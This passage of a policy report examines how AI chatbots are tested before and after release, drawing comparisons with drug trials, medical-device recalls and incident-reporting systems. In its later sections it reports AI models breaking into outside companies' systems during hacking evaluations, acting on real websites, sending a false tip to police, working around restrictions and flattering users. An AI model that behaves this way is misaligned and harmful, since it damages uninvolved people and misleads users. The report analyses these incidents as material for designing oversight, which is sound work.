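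None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. In the ICH E1 guideline, regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on a longer minimum for medicines that people will take for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) says that about 1,500 people should take the drug in all, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists the guideline as current.

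The reasoning is based partly on experience and partly on the rule of three. Most side effects of drugs first appear within a few months, so the six-month group is meant to show whether they become more or less common with time, and to catch delayed effects that occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. With 600 people, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 200. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, the true rate over the year is probably no higher than 3%.

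A 3% risk would mean 1,500 people harmed by a drug with 50,000 patients, but 3 million harmed by a chatbot with 100 million regular users. The guideline states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 people during their first year, the group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A harm that begins in the second year would not appear.

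Counting cases also works best for harms that are otherwise rare. If a drug causes sudden liver failure, one case among 100 healthy patients is alarming. But several of any 100 adults will become depressed in a year whether or not they use a chatbot, and only a comparison group can show whether the chatbot added to that number. ICH E1 makes an exception for drugs that might add to an already common illness, whose trials may need enough people to detect a stated increase. It also provides for larger or longer trials where there is reason to expect late effects, or where the benefit is small. A companion chatbot tested under ICH E1 would probably fall under at least one of these exceptions, so the standard numbers would be too low.

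### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people a year attempt suicide without the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with it. Write p₁ and p₂ for these two rates. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real, which is called its power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500 per arm, or 47,000 people in all. The researchers would expect about 24 attempts in one arm and 47 in the other. For questionnaire scores, the equivalent formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the difference between the arms' mean scores, measured in standard deviations.

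| Outcome | Change the trial should detect | People per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very rare event | From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| Rare event | From 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| Uncommon event | From 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| Questionnaire score | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| Questionnaire score | 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |

These numbers assume that everyone stays in the trial and follows instructions. At the drop-out rate in Kirk and colleagues' study, the 23,500 would become about 26,000, and at the rate in Fang and colleagues' study, about 61,000. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, lost a similar share, with only 37.1% returning. Failure to follow instructions can matter even more than drop-out. If a fifth of the people in the chatbot arm never used it, the rate there would rise to 1.8 per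 1,000 instead of 2, and each arm would need about 34,000 people.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot made depression worse by one standard deviation in the most vulnerable 1% of users and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 157,000 people per arm. A trial of only vulnerable people would be far smaller, but an ethics board might reasonably refuse to let researchers give them a chatbot suspected of making them worse. Taking a chatbot away from people who already use it would be easier to justify.

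Money is probably not the main obstacle. Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid each person $22.25 for completing the surveys, and at that rate 47,000 people would cost about $1 million. A year of surveys would cost several times more, which is still a small sum for a frontier developer. Recruiting more people would not shorten the year, however. Learning about the outcome is also harder than funding the trial. A company can see that someone has stopped logging in but not that they are in hospital, so the trial would need participants' permission to consult their medical records.

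### Early warnings

Researchers can run shorter trials with fewer participants by measuring something that changes before the harm appears. Drug regulators call this a surrogate. For example, a cancer drug can get accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours. Kirk and colleagues used several surrogates. One was the end-of-week sadness, which they call separation distress. Another was whether people would spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, which 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation.

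They also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that occurs in addiction, and found it in 23% of participants. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed feelings. These are high rates for a four-week trial, and a regulator could use them to compare two chatbots long before any difference in illness emerged.

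It is unclear whether these surrogates predict illness. Separation distress rose over the month while emotional and social health stayed the same. The damage may come later, or missing a chatbot may be as harmless as missing a television series that has ended. People who felt more distress expressed stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, but those intentions are also only a surrogate. The goodbyes are hard to interpret too, because they were fairly common even with the coldest version, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

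Changes in whom people turn to for support may be closer to the harm. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and Maes, 2026) describes a 28-day study, conducted with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Time spent with other people is a better measure still, because a drop in it plausibly leads to loneliness. In the deactivation trial, people who were socialising more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, and this seemed to account for part of the benefit. But that analysis was exploratory, and Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction without any loss of social time.

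Users' preferences are the only early measure that developers already collect in bulk, and they can be misleading. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, so they may be selecting for sycophancy even though it makes people less satisfied with their friends.

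Validating a surrogate requires running a few long trials. If the chatbots that caused the most separation distress at four weeks also caused the most depression at twelve months, later models could reasonably pass or fail on the four-week result. Until someone has run such trials, a bad result on a surrogate is a good reason to investigate further, but a good result offers little reassurance.

### Whether any authority requires such trials

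None of the frontier AI laws and bills described earlier requires a developer to follow people over time before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. The EU's optional real-world tests can last as long as the main exposure period recommended in ICH E1, but they are only for high-risk uses.

The FDA has come closest to addressing this kind of testing. On November 6, 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, discussed generative AI in mental health. The discussion covered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative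 AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists the effects of long-term use among the concerns raised.

The committee could only advise, and Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) describes the agency as just beginning to develop its rules for such devices. AGG's *Paranoid Android*, another law firm's review of the meeting, raises the more basic question of whether mental health chatbots should count as medical devices at all. If only products sold as treatment count, most of the relevant use will fall outside the rules. A third of the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues enrolled had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most had used general-purpose chatbots, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship.

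Legislatures have moved faster. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills across the United States in 2026, 16 of which became law. It also links sustained chatbot use to delusions, emotional dependence and suicide. Some companies study repeated use voluntarily. Google DeepMind's ethics board reviewed one such experiment, *Tailored to you* (2026), on how personalised models affect what people disclose and whether they take advice. When testing is voluntary, the company also decides how long the study lasts and whether a bad result delays release.

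### Models that change faster than a trial

The most practical objection to year-long trials is that the model may be withdrawn before they end. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in seven months. Waiting a year for results would delay the model's benefits to users and leave it out of date at release. A developer that released the model during the trial would get results for a product it had already withdrawn.

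Drug regulators have dealt with part of this problem by letting companies submit some evidence after approval. Under ICH E1, a company can usually apply for approval with six months of data, and in the European Union it may send the twelve-month results after approval. A chatbot developer could likewise release a model after a trial of a few weeks and keep studying the same people. The later results would come too late for that release but could inform the next one. The guideline also treats late side effects in a related drug as a reason for a longer trial of the new one, and a regulator could apply the same rule to models from one family.

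Another reply is that the habits people form with a service may outlast several models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked every version of ChatGPT, so they did not need to know which one anyone was using. A developer could run a permanent trial that always gave one group its latest chatbot and another group a plainer one. The trial would show whether the service was causing harm over the years, though it could not easily show which update was responsible.

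Researchers can also test the effects of a trait instead of a particular model. Kirk and colleagues measured how people responded to each level of warmth, then scored 100 existing models on the same scale, where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the warmest version in the trial. Attachment peaked at about 0.5. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28, and models have become warmer each year. A developer could score an unreleased model from its answers to 100 prompts and see whether it had moved closer to the peak. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might be detectable within hours on a similar scale for flattery.

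This assumes that people respond to warmth in a new model as they did in an altered Llama, which nobody has tested. The changes that made Llama warmer also made it more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery rather than warmth. A scale also exists only for traits that someone has already tested in a trial. If a new chatbot were the first to telephone users who had been silent for a day, its developer would have no scale to consult and would have to run a new trial with people.

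## Records after release: harms that passed the tests

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it tested the new version with a small number of users. They liked it, which helped persuade the company to go ahead. Post-release records of this update, and of medical products with much longer histories, give some idea of which harms testing misses and how long people take to notice them.

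### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI says that a ChatGPT update at that time went through several checks. Automated evaluations measured its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

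The evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had measured what these testers noticed, and OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

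The A/B test shared a bias with the training, so a larger test would not have helped. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable, which then scored as an improvement in a test based partly on ratings. Each of the update's changes had also looked beneficial on its own, and they may have caused the problem only in combination.

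OpenAI found the problem quickly after release. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days exposed many people. The sycophancy could be detected this quickly because it was common and visible in single answers. Two days of monitoring would have found nothing if the only effect had been a dependence that took months to form.

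OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early phase in which volunteer users give feedback.

The rule about impressions is the most useful of these for unforeseen harms, because a tester can feel uneasy about a problem that no one has named or measured. It is also the hardest to apply, because testers probably feel the same unease about many harmless updates. OpenAI did not report how often that had happened, so one correct hunch is weak evidence that hunches are reliable.

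OpenAI also learned that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. Tests that suited the product in 2024 could therefore have become inadequate by 2025 even if the model had not changed.

### Harm before release, and harm from the test

GPT-4o caused harm after it was tested and released, but other OpenAI models caused harm during a test. In July 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that they were running with reduced safeguards for the test. A law that controlled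 only public release would not have prevented the break-in.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner built all four tests, and a configuration error connected them to the real internet.

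Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder events. During evaluations and internal use, Claude acted in ways it should not have on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test on July 18. The tip ended up in the spam records, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later.

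These tests produced useful information. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping, and it is changing its training to reduce this. However, the people affected were not users and, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part. A law that required much more testing of agents would also create more opportunities for such accidents, unless it set rules for containing the tests.

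The incidents were also hard to find in the company's own files. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a group of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

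### AI medical devices

A few incidents at two companies cannot show how often testing fails. Medical devices that use AI have a longer record, and they can be compared because their makers did very different amounts of testing before sale.

The United States has three main routes to market for these devices. Under 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and does not have to run a prospective study, which would test the device on new patients. The De Novo route is for novel devices with no such equivalent, and the maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, usually requires clinical trials.

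Nearly all AI devices have used the first route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that a device can be equivalent to an older one that had little evidence behind it, so later products inherit the gaps in evidence. As its title indicates, almost none of the devices on sale have been tested to see whether patients do better.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

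That share is slightly misleading because the recently cleared devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. But a second calculation by Lee and colleagues allows for this and gives a similar result. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. So many of these faults were probably present at clearance, and a longer or better test might have found them.

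Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% range 1.6 to 4.7), after they adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other makers, which the researchers think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

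A later study found a weaker link between validation and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The unadjusted comparison was similar to the earlier one, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain, and their ranges overlapped almost completely.

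One likely reason is that hardware breaks. Devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, may have adjusted for too much, because their model controls for whether a device already had problem reports. If poor testing causes faults that lead to reports and then recalls, that adjustment would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The evidence favours clinical testing, but the benefit could easily be smaller than a factor of 2.8.

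The most common recorded problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned use, including people failing to use the software as its maker expected. A maker that tests its software only on stored scans will not discover such problems, because nobody uses the device in those tests. People can presumably use a general-purpose chatbot in more ways that its developer did not expect, because it has no single intended use.

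### Medicines

New medicines face much more demanding tests. As *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains, the FDA has traditionally expected at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. Even so, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) reports that 71 of the 222 new medicines approved in that decade, or 32%, later had a serious safety event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

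The study counted 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent label warning), 59 safety communications to doctors or the public, and 3 withdrawals. In nearly all cases, the FDA learned something important about a drug and still judged it worth having. The approval may therefore have been right even though the trials missed a harm that was discovered later.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 69.2% of the 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action. This rate is much higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but it includes ordinary new label warnings, which they did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, over a shorter period.

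| Record | Products | Share with a later problem | Time until the problem | What counts as a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI devices, Lee and colleagues | 950 | 6.3% | 43.4% of recalls within a year | Recall |
| AI devices, Ren and colleagues | 903 | 4.8% | Median 458 days | Recall |
| New medicines, Downing and colleagues | 222 | 32% | Median 4.2 years | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication |
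| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval | 52 | 69.2% | Median 2.2 years | The same, or any new warning on the label |

The table does not show that AI devices are safer than medicines, because the studies count different things, and regulators and doctors watch new medicines closely. A low figure can mean that a product rarely does harm or that few people are looking for harm.

The delays in discovering drug harms also need care when applied to AI. Some drug harms take years to discover because they are rare and prescriptions accumulate slowly. A popular chatbot is used so often that even a very rare harm can occur within days, and the main obstacle is recognising it. But having many users does not speed up a harm that takes four years to develop in each person.

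### Reports, rates and missing denominators

If a third of new medicines need a serious correction after two good trials, a testing regime that ends at release is incomplete. Post-market surveillance tracks harms after release, usually through adverse event reports. Makers must report harms to an authority, while doctors, customers and others may do so voluntarily.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designers of a reporting system must decide: which events count, what information each report contains, who reports and how soon, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. The FDA sorts drug reports by how serious the event was, whether anyone had documented it before, and whether the product seems to have caused it. A useful report on an AI system would also need the exact version of the model, its standing instructions,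 the tools it could use and the relevant part of the conversation, because investigators could not reproduce the failure without them.

Reports by themselves do not give a rate. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × harm rate × share of harms that people report

Suppose users report 40 deleted databases for one coding agent and 10 for another. If the first agent carried out 400 million tasks and the second 10 million, the second deletes databases ten times as often per task, assuming both agents' users report the same share of deletions. If only one deletion in 20 is reported, both true rates are 20 times the reported rates.

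Even choosing which uses to count can be hard. Anthropic's four break-ins amount to one in 120 million if all 481 million transcripts in the wider search are counted, but a great many of those came from models with no internet connection, which could not have broken into anything. Dividing the first three incidents by the 141,000 transcripts in the first search gives one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times as high. The rate in the misconfigured tests alone must have been higher still. A regulator who asked only for "incidents per use" would let the developer choose among these rates.

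As in a trial, investigators also need a comparison for any harm that can occur without the product. If 3 in 10,000 adults develop psychosis each year, about 150,000 of 500 million users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. Thousands of reports of users becoming psychotic would therefore be compatible with either a harmless or a harmful product.

Statisticians can get some information without knowing the number of uses, by comparing reports with each other. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

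(share of this product's reports that concern the harm) / (share of other products' reports that concern it)

If 30 of 300 reports about one agent concern deleted files, compared with 100 of 10,000 for all other agents, the ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. That is a good reason to investigate, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the agent deletes files. A news story about deleted files could raise it by prompting more people to report them.

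AI developers could do better than this because they know how often people use each version of a hosted model, whereas a drug company doesn't know how many of its pills people take. With those counts, a regulator could use the method of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American system that compares observed with expected cases as data arrive instead of waiting for a fixed date. Gailmard and colleagues cite this system as evidence that continuous analysis finds problems sooner. They consider usage statistics essential for interpreting AI incidents but leave how to obtain them to later work.

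#### A reporting system for AI

Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system with a compulsory and a voluntary part. The main developers would have to report a narrow set of very severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger people. Customers, companies that build on the models and ordinary users could report anything else. A firm that reported promptly and openly would have some protection from punishment, unless it had been wilfully negligent. Existing agencies would handle the reports in their own fields, so a fault in a medical device would go to the FDA. Researchers would have access to anonymised data.

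Gailmard and colleagues start with a narrow reporting duty because a broad one could bury the serious reports, a real danger for a service with billions of uses a day. But an unforeseen harm is unlikely to be on the compulsory list. The AI laws already in force have the same drawback, since their reporting duties cover defined incidents. Reports of GPT-4o's sycophancy would have depended on the voluntary part of the system, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems tend to miss events. They recommend regular reviews of the list, which would help with the second case of a new harm but not the first. A regulator could also borrow the FDA's category of unexpected events and require developers to report any serious effect missing from their own risk assessment.

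Medical device recalls show the risk of relying on reports. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database, which contains compulsory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from others, and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Reports were a useful warning when people filed them, since half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had a recall.

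Outside researchers can find some harms that official channels miss. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998. It investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer treatments and anticoagulants that neither clinical trials nor ordinary reporting had detected. An AI equivalent would need access to conversations, which contain far more private detail than most medical reports, so it would probably have to rely on users who agree to share them.

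Whether to protect companies from punishment when they report harms is a harder choice. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots who report their own errors from some penalties, and Gailmard and colleagues credit its anonymous reports with improving safety culture in aviation. But a pilot is usually on board the aircraft and so has a strong reason to avoid a crash, while an AI company may lose little when its product harms a stranger. If reporting the harm also reduced what the company owed the victim, the extra information would come at the victim's expense. Protecting companies from fines but not from compensation claims would avoid the worst of this problem.

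### What individual cases can prove

A single well-documented case can be more useful than a large set of clean test results because it can prove that a harm is possible or identify a particular gap in testing. The July 2026 case showed that a model under test could damage an outside company, and the GPT-4o case identified a gap in testing for sycophancy.

A single case cannot establish how common a harm is, or whether a stricter rule would have prevented it. Once people know the outcome, they can easily think of a test that would have caught the problem. A sycophancy evaluation would very likely have caught the one in GPT-4o. But in early 2025 OpenAI could have written evaluations for many other worries, and the case does not show which of those would have been a waste of time.

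The number of known incidents does not show which company is safest. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented cases partly because they searched for them and published the results. A company that never read its transcripts would have nothing to disclose. Public databases are also limited by the information they receive. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Anthropic's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary. It mentions three organisations and the months from April to July, so it omits the January incident.

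The largest bias in these records is that they usually omit the harms that testing prevented. If a developer discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice and retrains it before release, no patient suffers and no newspaper reports it. Suppose the public knows of four harms that testing missed. Those four cases would look the same whether the tests had caught 96 others, stopping 96% of the harms, or only one other, stopping 20%.

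The United States refused to approve thalidomide, and the harm this prevented was unusually easy to see because the drug was sold in other countries. When a developer abandons a version of a frontier model, that version isn't sold anywhere else, so no such comparison is possible.

Developers could provide part of the missing information by reporting near misses, as pilots do. For each release, a company could list the serious faults its tests found, which test found each one, and what it changed in response. Combined with the harms discovered later, these lists would give a rough estimate of how much each kind of test catches, though they would still omit harms that nobody had noticed. A regulator would probably have to make the reports compulsory, because people outside the company would not otherwise know that a release had been stopped.

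## Speed against evidence: what delay and haste cost

More testing finds more flaws, but it also makes people wait longer for a useful model. A developer or regulator can weigh the two by testing for as long as the harm that another period of testing is expected to avert exceeds the loss from the delay.

### When to stop testing

Write p for the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d for the chance that another month of testing would find that flaw, L for the harm the flaw would do after release, and c for the cost of a month's delay. Another month is worthwhile if

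p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of having a flaw that would cost $100 billion, a month of testing would find such a flaw 40% of the time, and each month of delay costs $1 billion. The first month of testing would avert an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.4 × $100 billion = $2 billion, twice what it costs. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95), or 3.1%, so the second month is worth less than the first.

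| Month of testing | Chance of a flaw at the start | Harm the month should avert | Cost of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.7 | 1 |

The developer should therefore release the model after two clean months of testing. The remaining 1.9% chance of a flaw carries an expected loss of 1.9. A third month of testing would remove only 40% of that, or about 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from a month's delay. If the loss from delay is the benefit that users miss each month, the model must also stay in use for about two months to make up for the remaining risk.

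The answer depends heavily on the 5% chance of a flaw, which is usually a guess. A developer who put it at 2% would release the model without any testing, and one who put it at 10% would wait three months. People may disagree about how long to test only because they estimate this chance differently.

The rule can also mislead if testers apply it one month at a time, so they have to judge a long trial as a whole. Suppose the flaw causes a delayed harm that tests cannot detect for five months but have an 80% chance of detecting in the sixth. Judged separately, each of the first five months looks worthless. But if the harm would cause a loss of 200, the full six months would avert an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 and cause a loss of only 6.

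For an unforeseen harm, d is zero as long as the tests are designed to detect something else. Another month of the same tests then has no value, however severe the harm, so a developer would do better to change the tests than to extend them.

### Irreversible harms and rival releases

L depends on what happens after release. A developer can prevent most of the harm by spotting the flaw quickly and withdrawing the model, but withdrawal comes too late if the harm is irreversible or the developer has published the model's weights. A rival can change both sides of the calculation. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

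| Situation | Changed number | Clean months before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | None | 2 |
| The harm is irreversible and ten times as large | L = 1,000 | 6 |
| Quick withdrawal would prevent 90% of the harm | L = 10 | 0 |
| A rival's model would cause 70% of the same harm anyway | L = 30 | 0 |
| A rival's model already gives users most of the benefit | c = 0.3 | 4 |
| The developer would lose customers to the rival | c = 2.5 | 0 |

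A harm ten times as large requires only four more months of testing, because each month that finds no flaw removes a good part of the remaining risk. This holds only while the test keeps finding 40% of flaws. If the test cannot detect some flaws, the risk stops falling and no amount of further testing is enough.

The last three rows show why competition causes so much argument. If a terrorist could get the same help from a rival's chatbot, holding one model back achieves little. But a flaw such as GPT-4o's sycophancy belongs to a particular model, and a rival's release doesn't make it less harmful. In that case, the rival's product is a reason for society to wait longer, because users already have a good alternative. The developer still has an incentive to hurry because it loses customers to the rival, so a delay can hurt its business without doing much harm to the public.

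### Economic models of adoption and approval

The example treats release as all or nothing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society can instead adopt a new technology one sector at a time while learning whether it is dangerous. The technology makes each sector more productive but may also lead to a disaster, after which some sectors may be unable to stop using it. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

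Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, the danger has a 40% chance of becoming apparent each year. After one year with no sign of danger, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to 13%, and after five such years it falls to about 2%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

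They also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. In their model, a more productive technology brings larger benefits but also does more damage if it goes wrong. When the potential damage is large enough, it outweighs the benefits of speed. This is a useful reply to the argument that a very powerful AI model is too valuable to delay, but it works only if the damage grows along with the benefits. That seems plausible for hacking ability, which helps both attackers and defenders, and less so for a model that has only become better at translation.

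Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule or tax for every sector helps but generally cannot produce the best result, since the risks differ between sectors. This favours restricting an AI system's use in power grids, for example, before its use in spreadsheets.

The case for waiting is strongest when learning about a danger doesn't depend on how much society uses the technology. For example, researchers can keep studying a model's hacking skills in the laboratory without releasing it. But they can't learn how millions of people will come to depend on a model before anyone uses it, so testing for that kind of harm requires some early use.

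*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) considers what happens when learning continues after a product's release. A company first runs costly experiments, then either releases the product once the evidence is good enough or gives up. More evidence arrives after release, and if it is bad enough, the product is withdrawn. The paper compares three regulatory tools: approval before release, compulsory withdrawal afterwards, and liability for harm.

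Liability makes a company more cautious, which is a mistake if most of the product's benefits go to other people. A vaccine maker, for instance, earns nothing from the people who stay healthy because their neighbours had the vaccine. If it had to pay for every injury the vaccine caused, it might abandon a vaccine that society badly needs. Henry and colleagues therefore favour shielding companies from liability when these outside benefits are large, but not when they are small. They also find that approval should be more lenient where liability already discourages companies.

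It is hard to say which case describes frontier AI. A model that finds flaws in widely used software protects many people who never pay for it, while a companion app mainly benefits its subscribers. One liability rule for all uses of a model would probably be too harsh for the security tool or too weak for the companion app. Less evidence is also needed before release if a model can be withdrawn, but only for harms that someone would notice in time.

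### What deadlines did to drug review

Drug regulators have decades of experience with pressure to decide quickly. The 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees came with target times for its reviews, originally 12 months for a standard application and 6 for a priority one. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied what happened as these deadlines approached. Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*

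One study found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before the review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are uncommon, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 27.8.

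Rushed reviewers may have approved drugs that they would have questioned with more time. Alternatively, difficult applications may take until the deadline to review, while easy ones finish early. FDA officials disputed the findings in a letter to the journal. The study is reasonable evidence that deadlines can reduce review quality, but weak evidence of how much.

Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether this standard of proof is right. They looked for the threshold that would do the least harm overall, weighing the side effects of an ineffective drug against the deaths and illness that a rejected effective drug would have prevented.

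For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24% to 28%, so by this measure the FDA demands far too much evidence for drugs that treat it. But for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the conventional one. These results support people who think regulators delay too much, but only for severe diseases without good alternatives.

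The calculation also requires a reasonable estimate of how much harm a bad approval does. Researchers can base that estimate on the records of earlier drugs. No comparable figures exist for a frontier model with a new ability, so a regulator who copied this method would have to fill in the most important number by judgement.

### How long AI tests have lasted

Tests of AI models are much shorter than drug reviews, and some have become shorter over time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its forthcoming o3 model (Criddle, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of those testers said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

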